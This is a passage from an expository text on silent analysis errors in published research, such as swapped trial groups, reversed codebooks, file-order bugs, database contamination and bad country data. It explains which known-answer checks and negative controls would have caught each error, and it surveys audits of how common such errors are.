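If all the labels are swapped, checking one sample against an outside record will always reveal it. If 24 of 133 labels are wrong, checking one randomly chosen sample reveals the problem only 18% of the time, and checking ten reveals it 87% of the time. These figures assume the check is honest. Someone who is altering labels can also choose which samples to show, so another person has to pick the samples and get the true labels from the original source. The Duke case is therefore weak evidence that a routine check by the analysts themselves would have stopped the error, even though the check would have shown that labels were wrong.

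### The trial that reversed its two groups

In November 2018 *JAMA* published a trial of a three-month support programme for patients in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Patients in the programme appeared to need about half as much further hospital and emergency care as those given usual care. AJMC's *Intense Support for Hospitalized Patients With COPD Results in Fewer Readmissions* reported that the journal's editorial discussed why health systems might adopt such programmes. NEJM Journal Watch summarised the trial for doctors.

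Eleven months later the team withdrew the paper and published a corrected one. In *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019), Hanan Aboumatar and Robert Wise explain that a data-preparation file had swapped the two groups when it changed their codes from "1, 2" to "0, 1". Subtracting 1 from each code and subtracting each code from 2 both produce zeros and ones, but the second rule swaps the groups.

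| Result after six months | 2018 paper | Corrected 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| COPD-related hospital and emergency visits per patient, programme | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| The same, usual care | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Difference in quality-of-life score (higher is worse) | −6.69 (−12.97 to −0.40) | 5.18 (−2.15 to 12.51) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The analyst had written test programs, but their output showed only a variable called "arm", not the group names. Swapping the codes in an ordinary regression, like reversing a subtraction, changes only the sign of the estimated effect.

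The team found the error itself, then repeated the whole analysis, including the data preparation, and found a second error. The analysis had given patients who died *after* the six-month study period the worst possible quality-of-life score, 100, instead of treating their scores as missing. If the team had corrected only the group codes, −6.69 would have become +6.69, with an interval that excluded zero, and the team would have reported that the programme made patients' quality of life significantly worse. With both errors corrected, the interval includes zero. OPERA's physicists had also found one error, the loose plug, before finding a second, the faulty oscillator.

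The natural check is to pick a patient whose group is known from the trial's own records and look up that patient's group in the final analysis. Those records date from the day the patient joined and don't depend on the analyst's program. One patient would have been enough, since the swap affected everyone. The lookup has to use the variable that enters the final regression, because the original codes of 1 and 2 were correct. The record should also state the treatment in words. If the analyst receives only ones and twos and misunderstands which is which, the check won't catch the mistake.

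Johns Hopkins later adopted a version of this check. According to Aboumatar and Wise, its biostatistics centre now compares the group assignments in every trial analysis with a separate list from the trial team, at the beginning and end of each program, and a second analyst reviews the match.

A second analyst who wrote separate code but started from the same prepared file would also have missed the original error. For the correction, the team redid the data preparation, and two biostatisticians independently programmed the main outcomes.

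A reviewer who judged the result by its plausibility would have accepted the wrong answer, because it was the expected one, and questioned the corrected increase in hospital visits, which the notice calls "paradoxical".

### A reversed codebook in political psychology

Between 2010 and 2015 Brad Verhulst, Peter Hatemi and several co-authors published four papers on personality and political attitudes that reported three associations backwards. One of the main traits they studied was *psychoticism*, from the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model of personality. It covers impulsiveness, tough-mindedness and a disregard for rules, and a high score is not a sign of mental illness. The papers wrongly associated high psychoticism with conservative attitudes, and neuroticism and *social desirability* (the tendency to present oneself as better than one is) with liberal attitudes.

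The data came from an American and an Australian survey, which researchers began in the 1980s and later combined. In *Erratum to "Correlation not Causation"* (2016), quoted by Retraction Watch, Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Hatemi trace the error to the project's codebook, which lists what each number in the data file means. The codebook listed higher attitude scores as more conservative when they were more liberal. The 2010 paper was the first to use it, and *Corrigendum to The nature of the relationship between personality traits* confirms that the error carried over into the three later papers.

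The main analysis could not have revealed the reversal. It compared twins to estimate how much of the link between personality and attitudes comes from genes. Suppose the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) between one twin's personality and the other twin's attitudes is 0.30 for identical twins and 0.18 for fraternal twins. Fraternal twins share half as much of the relevant genetic variation, so doubling the difference gives a genetic part of 0.24. If the covariance between personality and attitudes within one person is 0.40, genes account for 60% of it. Reversing the attitude scores makes all four of these values negative, and the share is still 60%.

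The group therefore maintained that its main conclusions stood, and Hatemi told Retraction Watch that the sign did not matter in any of the papers. He is right about the arithmetic, but the sign matters to anyone who uses the reversed correlations. Steven Ludeke, the psychologist who noticed the error, replied that they were among the largest anyone had reported between personality and politics, and that other researchers cited them often. The statistician Andrew Gelman found the paper's causal analysis unconvincing regardless of the sign.

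Here too, people disagreed about whether the result was plausible. The corrigendum explains that some of the questions, such as whether people would like others to be afraid of them, suggested authoritarianism, which usually goes with conservatism. The link therefore seemed reasonable to the authors and reviewers. But the mistake was immediately obvious to Ludeke, who had just read widely on the subject for his doctoral exam.

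A better check uses two survey questions whose relationship isn't in doubt, such as churchgoing and approval of sex before marriage, if the survey asks about both. By 1999 behaviour geneticists had already reported a negative genetic correlation between church attendance and liberal sexual attitudes. If an analysis shows that frequent churchgoers are more permissive, a scale is probably backwards. The expected direction comes from outside the data, and the analyst can use the same codebook and program as in the main study. Sampling error is unlikely to hide a reversal, which would move a correlation of −0.3 to +0.3, because the standard error with 1,000 respondents is only about 0.03.

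One of the two questions has to come from outside the block that might be wrong. If the analyst picks two attitude questions, such as ones on military spending and the death penalty, the faulty codebook reverses both and the correlation between them stays the same, just as a consistent swap leaves accuracy unchanged. Comparing a respondent's original paper questionnaire with the final scores would also reveal the error, and the authors eventually found its source by going back to the original copies.

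It took three years to get that far. In July 2012 Ludeke's adviser, Colin DeYoung, emailed Hatemi to suggest that the attitude scales were coded backwards. Hatemi checked and answered that the directions were right. DeYoung and Ludeke asked for the data but did not receive it, and the two sides disagree about why. The fourth paper, published in *PLOS ONE* in March 2015, repeated the error. The journal required authors to share their data, so Ludeke could now score the questions from their wording, and he got the opposite correlations. He and a colleague, Stig Rasmussen, had meanwhile written a manuscript about the problem, which reached the original authors through peer review. In July 2015 *Correction* (Hatemi and Verhulst, 2015) changed the description of the attitude scores in the *PLOS ONE* paper so that higher values stood for more liberal positions.

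## Errors from file order, normalisation and one country's data

An analysis also depends on things its author didn't write, such as the order in which a computer lists files, a database of genomes, or another group's economic statistics. These have led to errors in chemistry, cancer research and climate economics. Testing the code on made-up numbers would have missed at least one of these errors, because the fault was in the input data.

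### How file order changed a predicted spectrum

Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to help identify molecules. Each hydrogen or carbon atom in a molecule responds to radio waves at a frequency that depends on its surroundings. Chemists express this frequency as a *chemical shift* in parts per million (ppm). To choose between possible structures, they compute the shifts each should produce and compare them with the measured shifts. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a protocol for this, with Python scripts to process the results.

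Most molecules can twist into several shapes, or *conformers*, so the predicted shift is an average over all of them. Conformers with low energy are more common and count for more. The weight of conformer *i* is

*w*<sub>i</sub> = exp(−*E*<sub>i</sub>/*RT*) / Σ exp(−*E*<sub>j</sub>/*RT*)

where *E* is a conformer's energy above the lowest one, and *RT* is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature.

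The chemist runs two calculations for each conformer, one for the energy and one for the shifts, and saves the results in separate files. Willoughby's script *nmr-data_compilation.py* (2013) gets a list of these files from the operating system and splits it into energy files and NMR files. It then pairs the files by their position in each list, which works only if both lists are in the same order. Some operating systems return file names alphabetically, but others don't.

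Take a molecule with three conformers:

| Conformer | Energy above the lowest (kcal/mol) | Weight | Shift of one carbon atom (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 174 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 172 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 168 |

The correct average is 172.8. If the energy files arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 but the NMR files in the order 2, 1, 3, the first two shifts get each other's weights and the average becomes 172.2. If the NMR files arrive in the order 3, 2, 1, it becomes 169.8. Every possible result lies between 168 and 174, so none looks wrong.

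The script's more detailed output doesn't reveal the error, because it labels each table of shifts with the name of the energy file in the same position. The shifts of conformer 2 can therefore appear under the name of conformer 1. When the script finishes, it prints that it has "successfully performed the Boltzmann weighting", the technical name for this kind of average.

The fault came to light in 2019 at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, where Philip Williams's group was looking for anticancer compounds in cyanobacteria. Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies* reports that a graduate student, Yuheng Luo, was verifying the group's NMR values with the script and got different numbers. When the students ran the code on their own computers, they found that the answer depended on the operating system. Bhandari Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019)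 announced the fault in *Characterization of Leptazolines A–D*, the paper that described the new compounds. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected hundreds of studies* gives their values for one shift:

| Operating system | Predicted shift |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 | 172.4 |

The "hundreds of studies" in that headline is a guess. According to Vice, 158 studies had cited the protocol, but not all of them had used the script. Rob Keyzers, a chemist in New Zealand, had cited the protocol that year but had not used the script. The number of affected studies is hard to establish because chemists rarely report which operating system they used.

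### Would a published example have shown it?

A chemist could have run a positive control by testing the script on a worked example whose correct averages were already in print. Whether this would have exposed the fault depends mainly on the operating system. The script gives the right answer on Windows 10 and Mavericks, so the test would have correctly passed there. But that pass would not have shown that the script worked on a colleague's Ubuntu machine. It might not even have stayed valid for the same Mac, because upgrading from Mavericks to Mojave could have made the answer wrong without any change to the code. OPERA's fibre calibration had become invalid in much the same way. For this fault, the same-path condition covers the operating system as well as the script.

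The example also has to be sensitive. With two conformers, pairing the files wrongly changes the average by

error = (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>) × (*s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>)

where *s* is the shift. The error is zero if the two conformers have equal energies or equal shifts, and a rigid molecule with only one conformer can't reveal the fault at all. A good invented test would use shifts of 100 and 200 and put the second conformer 5 kcal/mol above the first. The correct average is then 100.02, and the wrong pairing gives 199.98.

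This test can still pass by luck. If the operating system listed the files in random order, the two lists would agree half the time with two conformers, but only one time in 720 with six. A test with many conformers, all with different weights and shifts, is therefore much safer.

The check also needs a tight tolerance, because the values from Windows and Mojave both round to 173. It has to compare the script's output with the correct *computed* value, not a measured one. Computed carbon shifts often differ from measured ones by a ppm or more even when the script works properly, so a chemist who compared the predictions with the measured spectrum of a familiar compound would probably have missed an error this small.

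Luo found the error through a similar comparison, because he had earlier values to check against and used a different computer. Another student with the same kind of computer as the original might have reproduced the original numbers exactly.

The repair is more reliable than any of these tests. The corrected *nmr-data_compilation.py* by Willoughby, Luo and Sun (2019) sorts the file names, then compares the conformer numbers in the two lists and stops if they don't match. This check runs on every molecule, whereas a worked example tests the script only when someone runs the example. The 2013 version already extracted the conformer number from every file name but never compared the numbers. The new check would still miss a file that a chemist had numbered wrongly.

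Calling the original omission careless would be unfair. According to a contributor to the Python forum thread *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies*, the developers tested the scripts on a system that sorts file names, and Python's documentation apparently did not state clearly until 2016 that file order depends on the system.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

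In March 2020 a group led by Rob Knight at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that different cancers carry different microbes. Its machine-learning programs could distinguish 33 types of cancer with near-perfect accuracy, using traces of microbial DNA. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024) reports that the journal retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. By then the paper had 610 citations and had been key to founding the company Micronoma.

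The first strong sign of error was in the names of the microbes. Abraham Gihawi and his colleagues looked at which microbes supposedly favoured which cancers (Zimmer, 2023, in the *New York Times*). Adrenal gland tumours appeared to contain a virus previously known only from shrimp in the Gulf of Mexico, and bladder cancer seemed to attract bacteria known only from seaweed. The implausibility of these results helped expose the error, although plausibility is often a poor guide, as the corrected COPD trial showed. The accuracy of the predictions could not have revealed the problem, because it doesn't depend on the microbes' names, just as it didn't depend on the gene names at Duke.

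Gihawi's team then joined Steven Salzberg's group at Johns Hopkins to reanalyse the data. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports two fundamental flaws. First, the original analysis counted human DNA as bacterial, which produced millions of false positives.

Human DNA can be counted as bacterial even when the arithmetic is correct. Sequencing a tumour sample produces short fragments of DNA sequence, called *reads*, nearly all of them human. The analyst removes the reads that match a reference copy of the human genome and compares the rest with a database of microbial genomes. But some published microbial genomes contain stretches of human DNA because the original laboratory sample was contaminated. If the first step misses a human read, that read can match one of these stretches, and the program counts it as a bacterium.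 Salzberg told MDedge that the findings were false positives due to "contamination in the database and flaws in their methods".

A negative control for this fault is human DNA with no microbes in it, for which the correct count is zero. The simplest version is made by cutting the reference human genome into artificial reads on a computer and running them through the analysis. That version is almost certain to pass despite the fault, because the first step removes every read that matches the reference and none of the artificial reads would reach the contaminated database. The reads that cause the error are the ones that differ from the reference, so to test the faulty step, the control has to use a different person's genome or human sequences that the reference lacks.

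### A microbe that nobody detected

The other flaw is in *normalisation*, which adjusts raw counts so that samples from different laboratories, with different total numbers of reads, can be compared. Gihawi and colleagues argue that this step added information about each sample's cancer type to the data, which the machine-learning programs could then use to identify the cancer.

A small invented example shows how this can happen to a microbe with no reads at all. It uses much simpler formulas than a real study would. The first step converts each count to

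value = log<sub>2</sub>((count + 0.5) / total reads in millions)

The 0.5 is there because zero has no logarithm. The second step is meant to reduce unwanted variation between samples while preserving differences between cancers. It moves each value nine-tenths of the way towards the average for its cancer type.

| Sample | Cancer | Count | Total reads (millions) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
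| 1 | A | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | −2.1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1.4 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 2.8 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 5.7 | −3.5 | −2.6 |

The raw counts contain no information about the cancers. After step 1 the values differ, but only because the samples have different totals, and the best single cut-off classifies four of the six samples correctly. After step 2 a cut-off of −2.25 classifies all six correctly. Step 2 used the cancer labels to calculate the new values, so a program that predicts the labels from those values is partly predicting them from the labels themselves.

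This suggests an easy negative control. The analyst adds an invented microbe with a count of zero in every sample before normalising the data, then trains the program on that microbe alone after normalisation. The program should do no better than guessing, but in the example it scores 100%.

The control was available in 2020, because anyone can add a column of zeros. The column has to go through the whole normalisation with the real microbes, and the program then has to use it alone, because one useless column among hundreds would not noticeably change the overall accuracy. The expected answer does not depend on the analysis. Requiring the normalised values to be identical would be too strict, because step 1 makes them differ whenever the totals differ, and the test would raise a false alarm even when nothing had leaked from the cancer labels.

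Two more familiar safeguards can miss the leak. One is to test the finished program on samples that were set aside. If the analyst normalises all the samples together before setting any aside, the labels have already affected the values in the test samples, and the accuracy on those samples is just as misleading.

Another safeguard is to shuffle the cancer labels at random and confirm that the program can no longer predict them. This exposes the fault only if the analyst shuffles the labels before normalisation. Normalisation then writes the shuffled labels into the data, and the program predicts them with high accuracy even though they are meaningless. If the analyst shuffles after normalisation, the check passes despite the fault, because the values still encode the original labels, which are unrelated to the shuffled ones.

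The column of zeros can't detect human reads that have ended up in the counts for real microbes, because it represents an invented microbe with no reads. Detecting both flaws takes two different negative controls.

A defender of the original finding could argue that the normalisation exaggerated a real signal. One way to test this is to train the program on the raw counts. If it still distinguishes the cancers, the label leak can't be the whole explanation. But that result would not show that the signal comes from microbes. Laboratories prepare their samples differently, so the amount of human DNA mistaken for microbial DNA may vary with the laboratory and therefore with the type of cancer. The defender would also have to remove the misclassified reads and check whether any signal remains.

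Salzberg, one of the critics, told MDedge that he can't prove there is no cancer microbiome, though he rejects the ones Knight's group reported. Neither the failed negative control nor the retraction establishes that tumours are free of microbes.

### Uzbekistan and the cost of climate change

In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published an estimate of the economic damage from climate change in *Nature*. They used past records to work out how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, then projected those effects forward. Fergana News reports that they projected global economic output would be 19% lower by 2050 and 62% lower by 2100 than it would be without warming, and that these figures were about three times higher than earlier estimates.

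On 6 August 2025 *Nature* published a commentary by researchers at Stanford University, who found that errors in the data for Uzbekistan had greatly inflated the estimate. Particle News's *Nature Retracts Influential Climate‑Economy Study Over Major Data, Method Flaws* gives the critics' recalculated loss for 2100 as roughly 23%, compared with about 62% in the paper. A third of 62% is about 21%, so the recalculated loss is close to the earlier estimates that the paper had seemed to overturn.

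It may seem odd that one country could matter so much in a study of the whole world. In a regression, which fits a line through the data, the influence of a wrong number depends on where it falls. Imagine five years of records in which the temperature runs from 2°C below average to 2°C above in steps of one degree, and growth is 3% every year. Temperature has no effect, so the slope of the line is zero. If someone enters growth of −17% in one year, the slope changes by

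change in slope = (*x* × *e*) / Σ*x*²

where *x* is that year's temperature relative to the average, *e* is the error in growth, and the sum runs over all five years. Here *e* is −20 points and the sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10.

| Data | Estimated effect of one extra degree on growth |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| False −17% in the hottest year | −4 points |
| Same data, hottest year left out | 0 |
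| False −17% in the year of average temperature | 0 |

A single false collapse does no harm in an ordinary year, but in a hot year it makes temperature appear to have a large effect. The projection then applies that false effect to every country expected to warm.

The Potsdam researchers accepted that the Uzbek data were wrong. According to the Daily Herald, they attributed the error to problems in processing the original data. They corrected it and also changed how their model controlled for underlying economic trends. The projected loss by 2050 then fell only from 19% to 17%, and Kotz said the estimates "in general get more robust".

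The fall from 62% to 23% and the fall from 19% to 17% are for different years, so they don't directly contradict each other. The larger problem is that the authors changed the data and the trend controls at the same time. To separate the two effects, a reader needs four estimates, one for each combination of old or corrected data with old or new controls. Herndon and colleagues published a table of this kind for the debt study. Without the two intermediate estimates, a reader can't tell whether the new controls made little difference or raised the estimate again after the data correction had lowered it. OPERA's two faults partly cancelled each other in this way. Better controls are a legitimate improvement, but they need a justification other than agreement with the original result.

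*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. In a statement that PIK's press office (2025) sent to Retraction Watch, the authors "broadly agree with the issues raised" and explain that the changes were too substantial for a correction. They maintain that climate change has substantial effects on productivity and that these outweigh the costs of ambitious climate action, in line with the wider research literature. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) confirms that they will submit a new version for peer review. The 17% figure is therefore provisional, and Particle News notes that the revised analysis has wider uncertainty than the original.

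### Comparing an outside record, and leaving one country out

Two routine checks could have drawn attention to Uzbekistan before publication. Comparing a country's figures with an outside record tests whether the data are right, and repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time tests how much the result depends on each country.

Only the comparison with national figures is a known-answer check. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the study used data for regions within countries instead of national data. An analyst could add up a country's regions for each year and compare the growth of the total with the national figures from a body such as the World Bank. Those figures existed at the time of the study, and a program can run the comparison for every country, so nobody has to suspect a particular one first.

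To satisfy the same-path condition, the analyst has to take the regional figures from the final file that enters the regression, because a check on the raw figures would miss mistakes made in later processing, such as converting currencies or adjusting for inflation. It helps to compare growth as well as levels. If every Uzbek figure were ten times too large, the levels would look badly wrong, but the growth rates would be correct and the estimate would not change. If the error began partway through the series, growth in the year it began would be badly wrong.

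Checking a national total against an outside record won't catch output moved from one region to another, because the total will still be right. The outside record must be independent of the data being checked, because two databases that copied the same faulty figure would agree.

Rerunning the analysis without one country is easy because it needs no outside record. In the five-year example, leaving out the hottest year moves the slope from −4 to 0. The slope would change by the same amount if growth in that year really had been −17%, so the check can't distinguish a real collapse from a data error. A large change is a reason to check the country's data but not to delete it, since an unusual but accurate record may be the best evidence in the data set.

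The test of influence can also miss errors shared by every country. If the same processing mistake had inflated the response to temperature in all of them, leaving any one out would barely change the result. The test would miss the mistake in the year of average temperature too, which was harmless here but could cause harm in a later study that used the same data for another purpose. The outside comparison could catch both mistakes.

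With regional data, the analyst has to leave out one whole country at a time, because a processing error at the national level can affect all of a country's regions. Leaving out one region at a time would keep the same error in the others, and the estimate would hardly move.

Regional data can mislead about uncertainty for a related reason, and critics had also objected that the study understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so they don't provide entirely separate evidence. If *n* regions have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

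*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent regions. Ten regions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. An analyst who treats them as ten will report an uncertainty less than half as large as it should be, and a fault that affects all ten will look like ten separate confirmations.

An outside economic record is less certain than the answer to 10 minus 3. Governments revise official statistics, and some publish unreliable ones, so a mismatch can be as hard to settle as the one over New Zealand's postwar growth. It makes sense to run both checks and start with the countries that fail both, because their figures are in doubt and the result depends on them.

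## How often audits find such errors in published work

Nobody knows what share of published results contain a silent error. The known cases can't be used to estimate it because they include only the errors someone found, but several groups have checked large sets of papers for particular kinds of mistake. They report data errors in 15% of retracted rheumatology papers, coding errors in about 25% of recent papers from leading economics and political science journals, and garbled gene names in 31% of articles that came with a gene list in a spreadsheet. These percentages measure different things, so it would make no sense to average them.

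### What retraction notices count

*The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reviewed 884 retraction notices in clinical and translational research. It found problems with generating or acquiring data in 367 notices (42%) and problems with preparing or analysing data in 248 (28%); 31 notices described both. Silent errors can fall into either group. Misidentified cell lines and positive results typed in as negative are acquisition errors, while a column swap like the one in Chang's program is an analysis error. The remaining 300 notices gave an unrelated reason or were too vague to classify, such as one that mentioned only "serious scientific errors".

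Most retractions involve misconduct. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found misconduct in 287 of 381 retracted articles (75.3%) and data errors without misconduct in 57 (14.9%). *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes 63.0% of 181 retractions to misconduct and 21.5% to honest error. The rest had no identifiable reason.

These are shares of retracted papers, so they are very weak evidence about papers in general. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 papers in a field contain a serious analysis error, that readers discover 50 of them, and that the authors retract ten. Someone who counts retraction notices would estimate the error rate at 0.1%, when the true rate is 10%.

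Several of the errors described earlier would not appear in such a count. Reinhart and Rogoff published errata, the political psychologists corrected their papers, and OPERA had nothing to retract. The Duke papers would probably count as misconduct, although some of their errors may have been accidental.

The notices are also a poor source on causes. According to *A Framework for Improving the Quality of Research in the Biological Sciences*, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* gave no reasons in its notices until 2015. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, therefore surveyed researchers about the data-management errors behind retractions. The 97 respondents described errors of almost every type and at every stage of the work, and most often attributed them to inattention. Respondents have a motive to blame inattention rather than something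 less innocent, and knowing that inattention caused an error doesn't show which check would have caught it.

### Gene names that turned into dates

Spreadsheet software converts text that looks like a date into a date, so the gene name MARCH1 becomes 1 March. The software gives no warning and leaves the rest of the list intact.

A 2016 audit, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, scanned 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. A program found gene lists in the files of 3,597 papers. The researchers opened every suspicious file, discarded ten false alarms and confirmed errors in 704 of those papers, or 19.6%. The rate was below 10% in *Bioinformatics* and three other journals, and above 20% in *Nature*, *Nature Genetics* and four others. Journals with a higher impact factor tended to have higher error rates, possibly because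 their papers come with more and larger data sets.

Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, tested whether the publicity had helped and found that it had not. In papers from 2014 to 2020, they found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 articles with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. This doesn't mean that the problem had grown by half, because their improved program also recognised the five-digit numbers that Excel uses internally for dates (1 March 2016 is 42430), and they searched a public archive instead of 18 chosen journals.

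*Gene Updater*, a paper about a repair tool, found a still higher rate, with date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022 (34.6%). That sample is small, counts files instead of articles, and comes from journals listed on a dashboard that tracks these errors, so the rate may be too high. The paper also notes that the genes MARC1 and MARCH1 can both turn into "Mar-01", and nobody can then tell which one it was unless the file includes a description or another identifier.

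An automated scan can find these errors because no gene is called "1 March". But this kind of consistency check would have missed the error in the shifted gene list from Duke, because every entry was a real gene name.

The scan also can't show whether a garbled name affected the study. If the authors did the analysis in other software and pasted the gene list into Excel at the end, only the attached list is wrong. If Excel converted the name at the start, the gene may have dropped out of every later step that matched genes by name. As a positive control to tell these cases apart, the authors could give MARCH1 an extreme value in a copy of the raw data, rerun the analysis, and check that the gene ranks first under its own name.

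### Coding errors in economics and political science

People who read the code can find a much wider range of mistakes. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who repeat published analyses, organised the largest effort of this kind in economics and political science. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers the first 110 papers examined, all published in 2022 or 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Teams reran the code, read it, and tried alternative analyses. They reproduced just over 85% of the published claims as printed.

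The teams nevertheless found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting nuisances such as missing software packages. They found errors in 26% of the 79 economics papers and 16% of the 31 political science papers, which works out to about 23% overall, slightly less than a quarter. The major errors included many duplicated observations, a statistical model different from the one the article described, and a main treatment variable mislabeled for many or all observations, as in the COPD trial.

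Not all the errors affected a study's conclusions, according to the article, but it doesn't give the share that did. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from 23 studies that teams reprogrammed in different software. Three showed major differences from the original and ten showed minor ones. Three out of 23 is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 34%, assuming the papers were chosen at random. A major difference may not be the original authors' mistake. Another team got noticeably different estimates just by using another version of the same software, much as the chemists' NMR script gave different answers on different computers.

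The article calls the 25% a likely underestimate, for good reason. Only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. In the rest, the teams started from a finished data set and could hardly have noticed a mistake made before that point. The COPD trial's swapped groups and the political psychologists' reversed codebook were both mistakes of this kind. Readers also overlook errors that are in front of them. If they spot a fraction *s* of the faulty papers, then

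true share = share found / *s*

so a finding of 25% would mean 50% if they spotted half. Experiments with planted errors are a way to estimate *s*.

The choice of papers could have raised the figure. Most teams picked a paper from a shortlist, and a team looking for weak work would have found more errors. But only 3.6% said they had chosen a paper because they doubted its main results. The journals were unusually strict about data and code. Journals without such rules may well publish more errors, but nobody could find them by the same method without the data and code.

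The article's most quoted result is that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction when teams made other reasonable choices, such as different control variables or a different sample. The remaining 28% therefore shouldn't be read as mistakes, and neither should the equal country weights in the debt study.

### When the published number comes out again but is wrong

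A result is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives the published number. Reinhart and Rogoff's result was reproducible, because anyone who opened their spreadsheet would have seen −0.1%. Rerunning the original code repeats its bugs, so a journal that runs this check before publication can catch missing files and mistyped tables, but not a formula that stops five rows too early.

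For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, which avoids the self-selection in the Institute for Replication's project. In the final published version, they could assess 143 of the papers. They reproduced 53.6% of these precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning that estimates came within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. They caution that whether a finding reproduces doesn't establish whether it is correct.

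The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ by a point or so, breaks the results down by what the analysts had to work with. A companion study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims on new data and found a significant result in the original direction for 151 of them. Put together, the tests run from the most dependent on the original work to the least:

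| Test | What it reuses | Success rate | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the authors' code on their data | Data and code | 88% of papers | Bugs in the code and mistakes in the data |
| Write new code for the authors' data | Data | 73% of papers | Mistakes made while preparing the data |
| Rebuild the data set from its sources | Source records | 38% of papers | Mistakes in the sources |
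| Collect new data | The claim, and often the original materials | 55% of claims | Flaws that both studies share |

Hidden errors that come to light once the analyst stops reusing the authors' work may explain some of the fall from 88% to 38%, but the fall doesn't measure the share of papers with such errors, because other things can lower the rate. An analyst who rebuilds a data set from a short description in an article has to guess at many steps, and a wrong guess also counts as a failure. Analysts also make mistakes. The rows contain different papers, and authors who share tidy code may be more careful than those who share nothing, in which case their papers would do better on any test. Isolating the effect of hidden bugs would require putting the same papers through the first three tests and tracing every mismatch to its cause.

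Artner, Verliefde and colleagues (2020), in *The Reproducibility of Statistical Results in Psychological Research*, tried to reproduce 232 key claims from 46 articles in three psychology journals. They used raw data obtained from the articles' authors and followed the published methods closely. They reproduced 163 of the claims (70%), which is close to the 73% in the second row, although Miske and colleagues counted papers rather than claims.

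Replicating a study with new data can't establish whether the original calculation was right. A replication may fail by chance or because the participants differ, even if the first study contained no error. It may also reproduce a wrong result if the second team uses the first team's faulty code, as OPERA's short-bunch test reused the faulty clock.

All these rates exclude papers that nobody could test. Miske and colleagues obtained the authors' data for only 146 of the 600 papers. Counting every paper without available data as a failure would lower the rate of at least approximate success from 72% to 17.5%. The lower figure fairly measures how much of the literature an outsider can verify, but not how much is wrong. Journal rules make a large difference to data availability, which was 16% for papers in journals with no sharing policy and 100% for papers in journals that required sharing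 and also checked reproducibility.

### How long errors last

The errors described in earlier sections came to light between three months (OPERA's loose plug) and about five years (Chang's flipped columns) after publication.

An average of the times from publication to exposure would be much too short, because it leaves out every error that is still hidden. If each faulty paper has a 10% chance of exposure in any given year, the average wait is ten years. Five years after publication, readers will have exposed 41% of the errors, after an average of 2.8 years. An estimate based only on those errors would make correction look more than three times as fast as it is.

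Audits can at least set lower limits on how often these errors occur. Every garbled gene name found in the 2016 scan was still in the posted file, and the oldest files dated from 2005. The coding errors in economics and political science had passed peer review and, at most of the journals, checks by a data editor whose job included rerunning the code.

### Whether expected results protect an error

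People tend to look harder for a bug when a result surprises them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants did a coding task in which a simple mistake was easy to make, and the researchers randomly varied whether that mistake led to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected.

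A difference of this size can add up over repeated checks. If there are 100 errors that produce expected results and 100 that produce surprising ones, a check that catches 50% of the first group and 60% of the second leaves 50 and 40. After three checks at the same rates, about 12 and 6 remain, so about two-thirds of the surviving errors support what people already believed. In practice, later checks would probably catch a smaller share, because the easy errors would already be gone.

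The experiment is strong evidence about the direction of the effect, since random assignment rules out surprising errors having been easier to make. It is weaker evidence about published research, because the applicants were checking their own short scripts for one simple mistake. A published error may have to get past co-authors, referees and readers with conflicting expectations, as the error that reversed political attitudes did.

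The known cases don't show whether errors last longer when they give expected results. Chang's structures conflicted with much of the biochemistry, yet his error lasted far longer than the one in the COPD trial, which gave the expected result.

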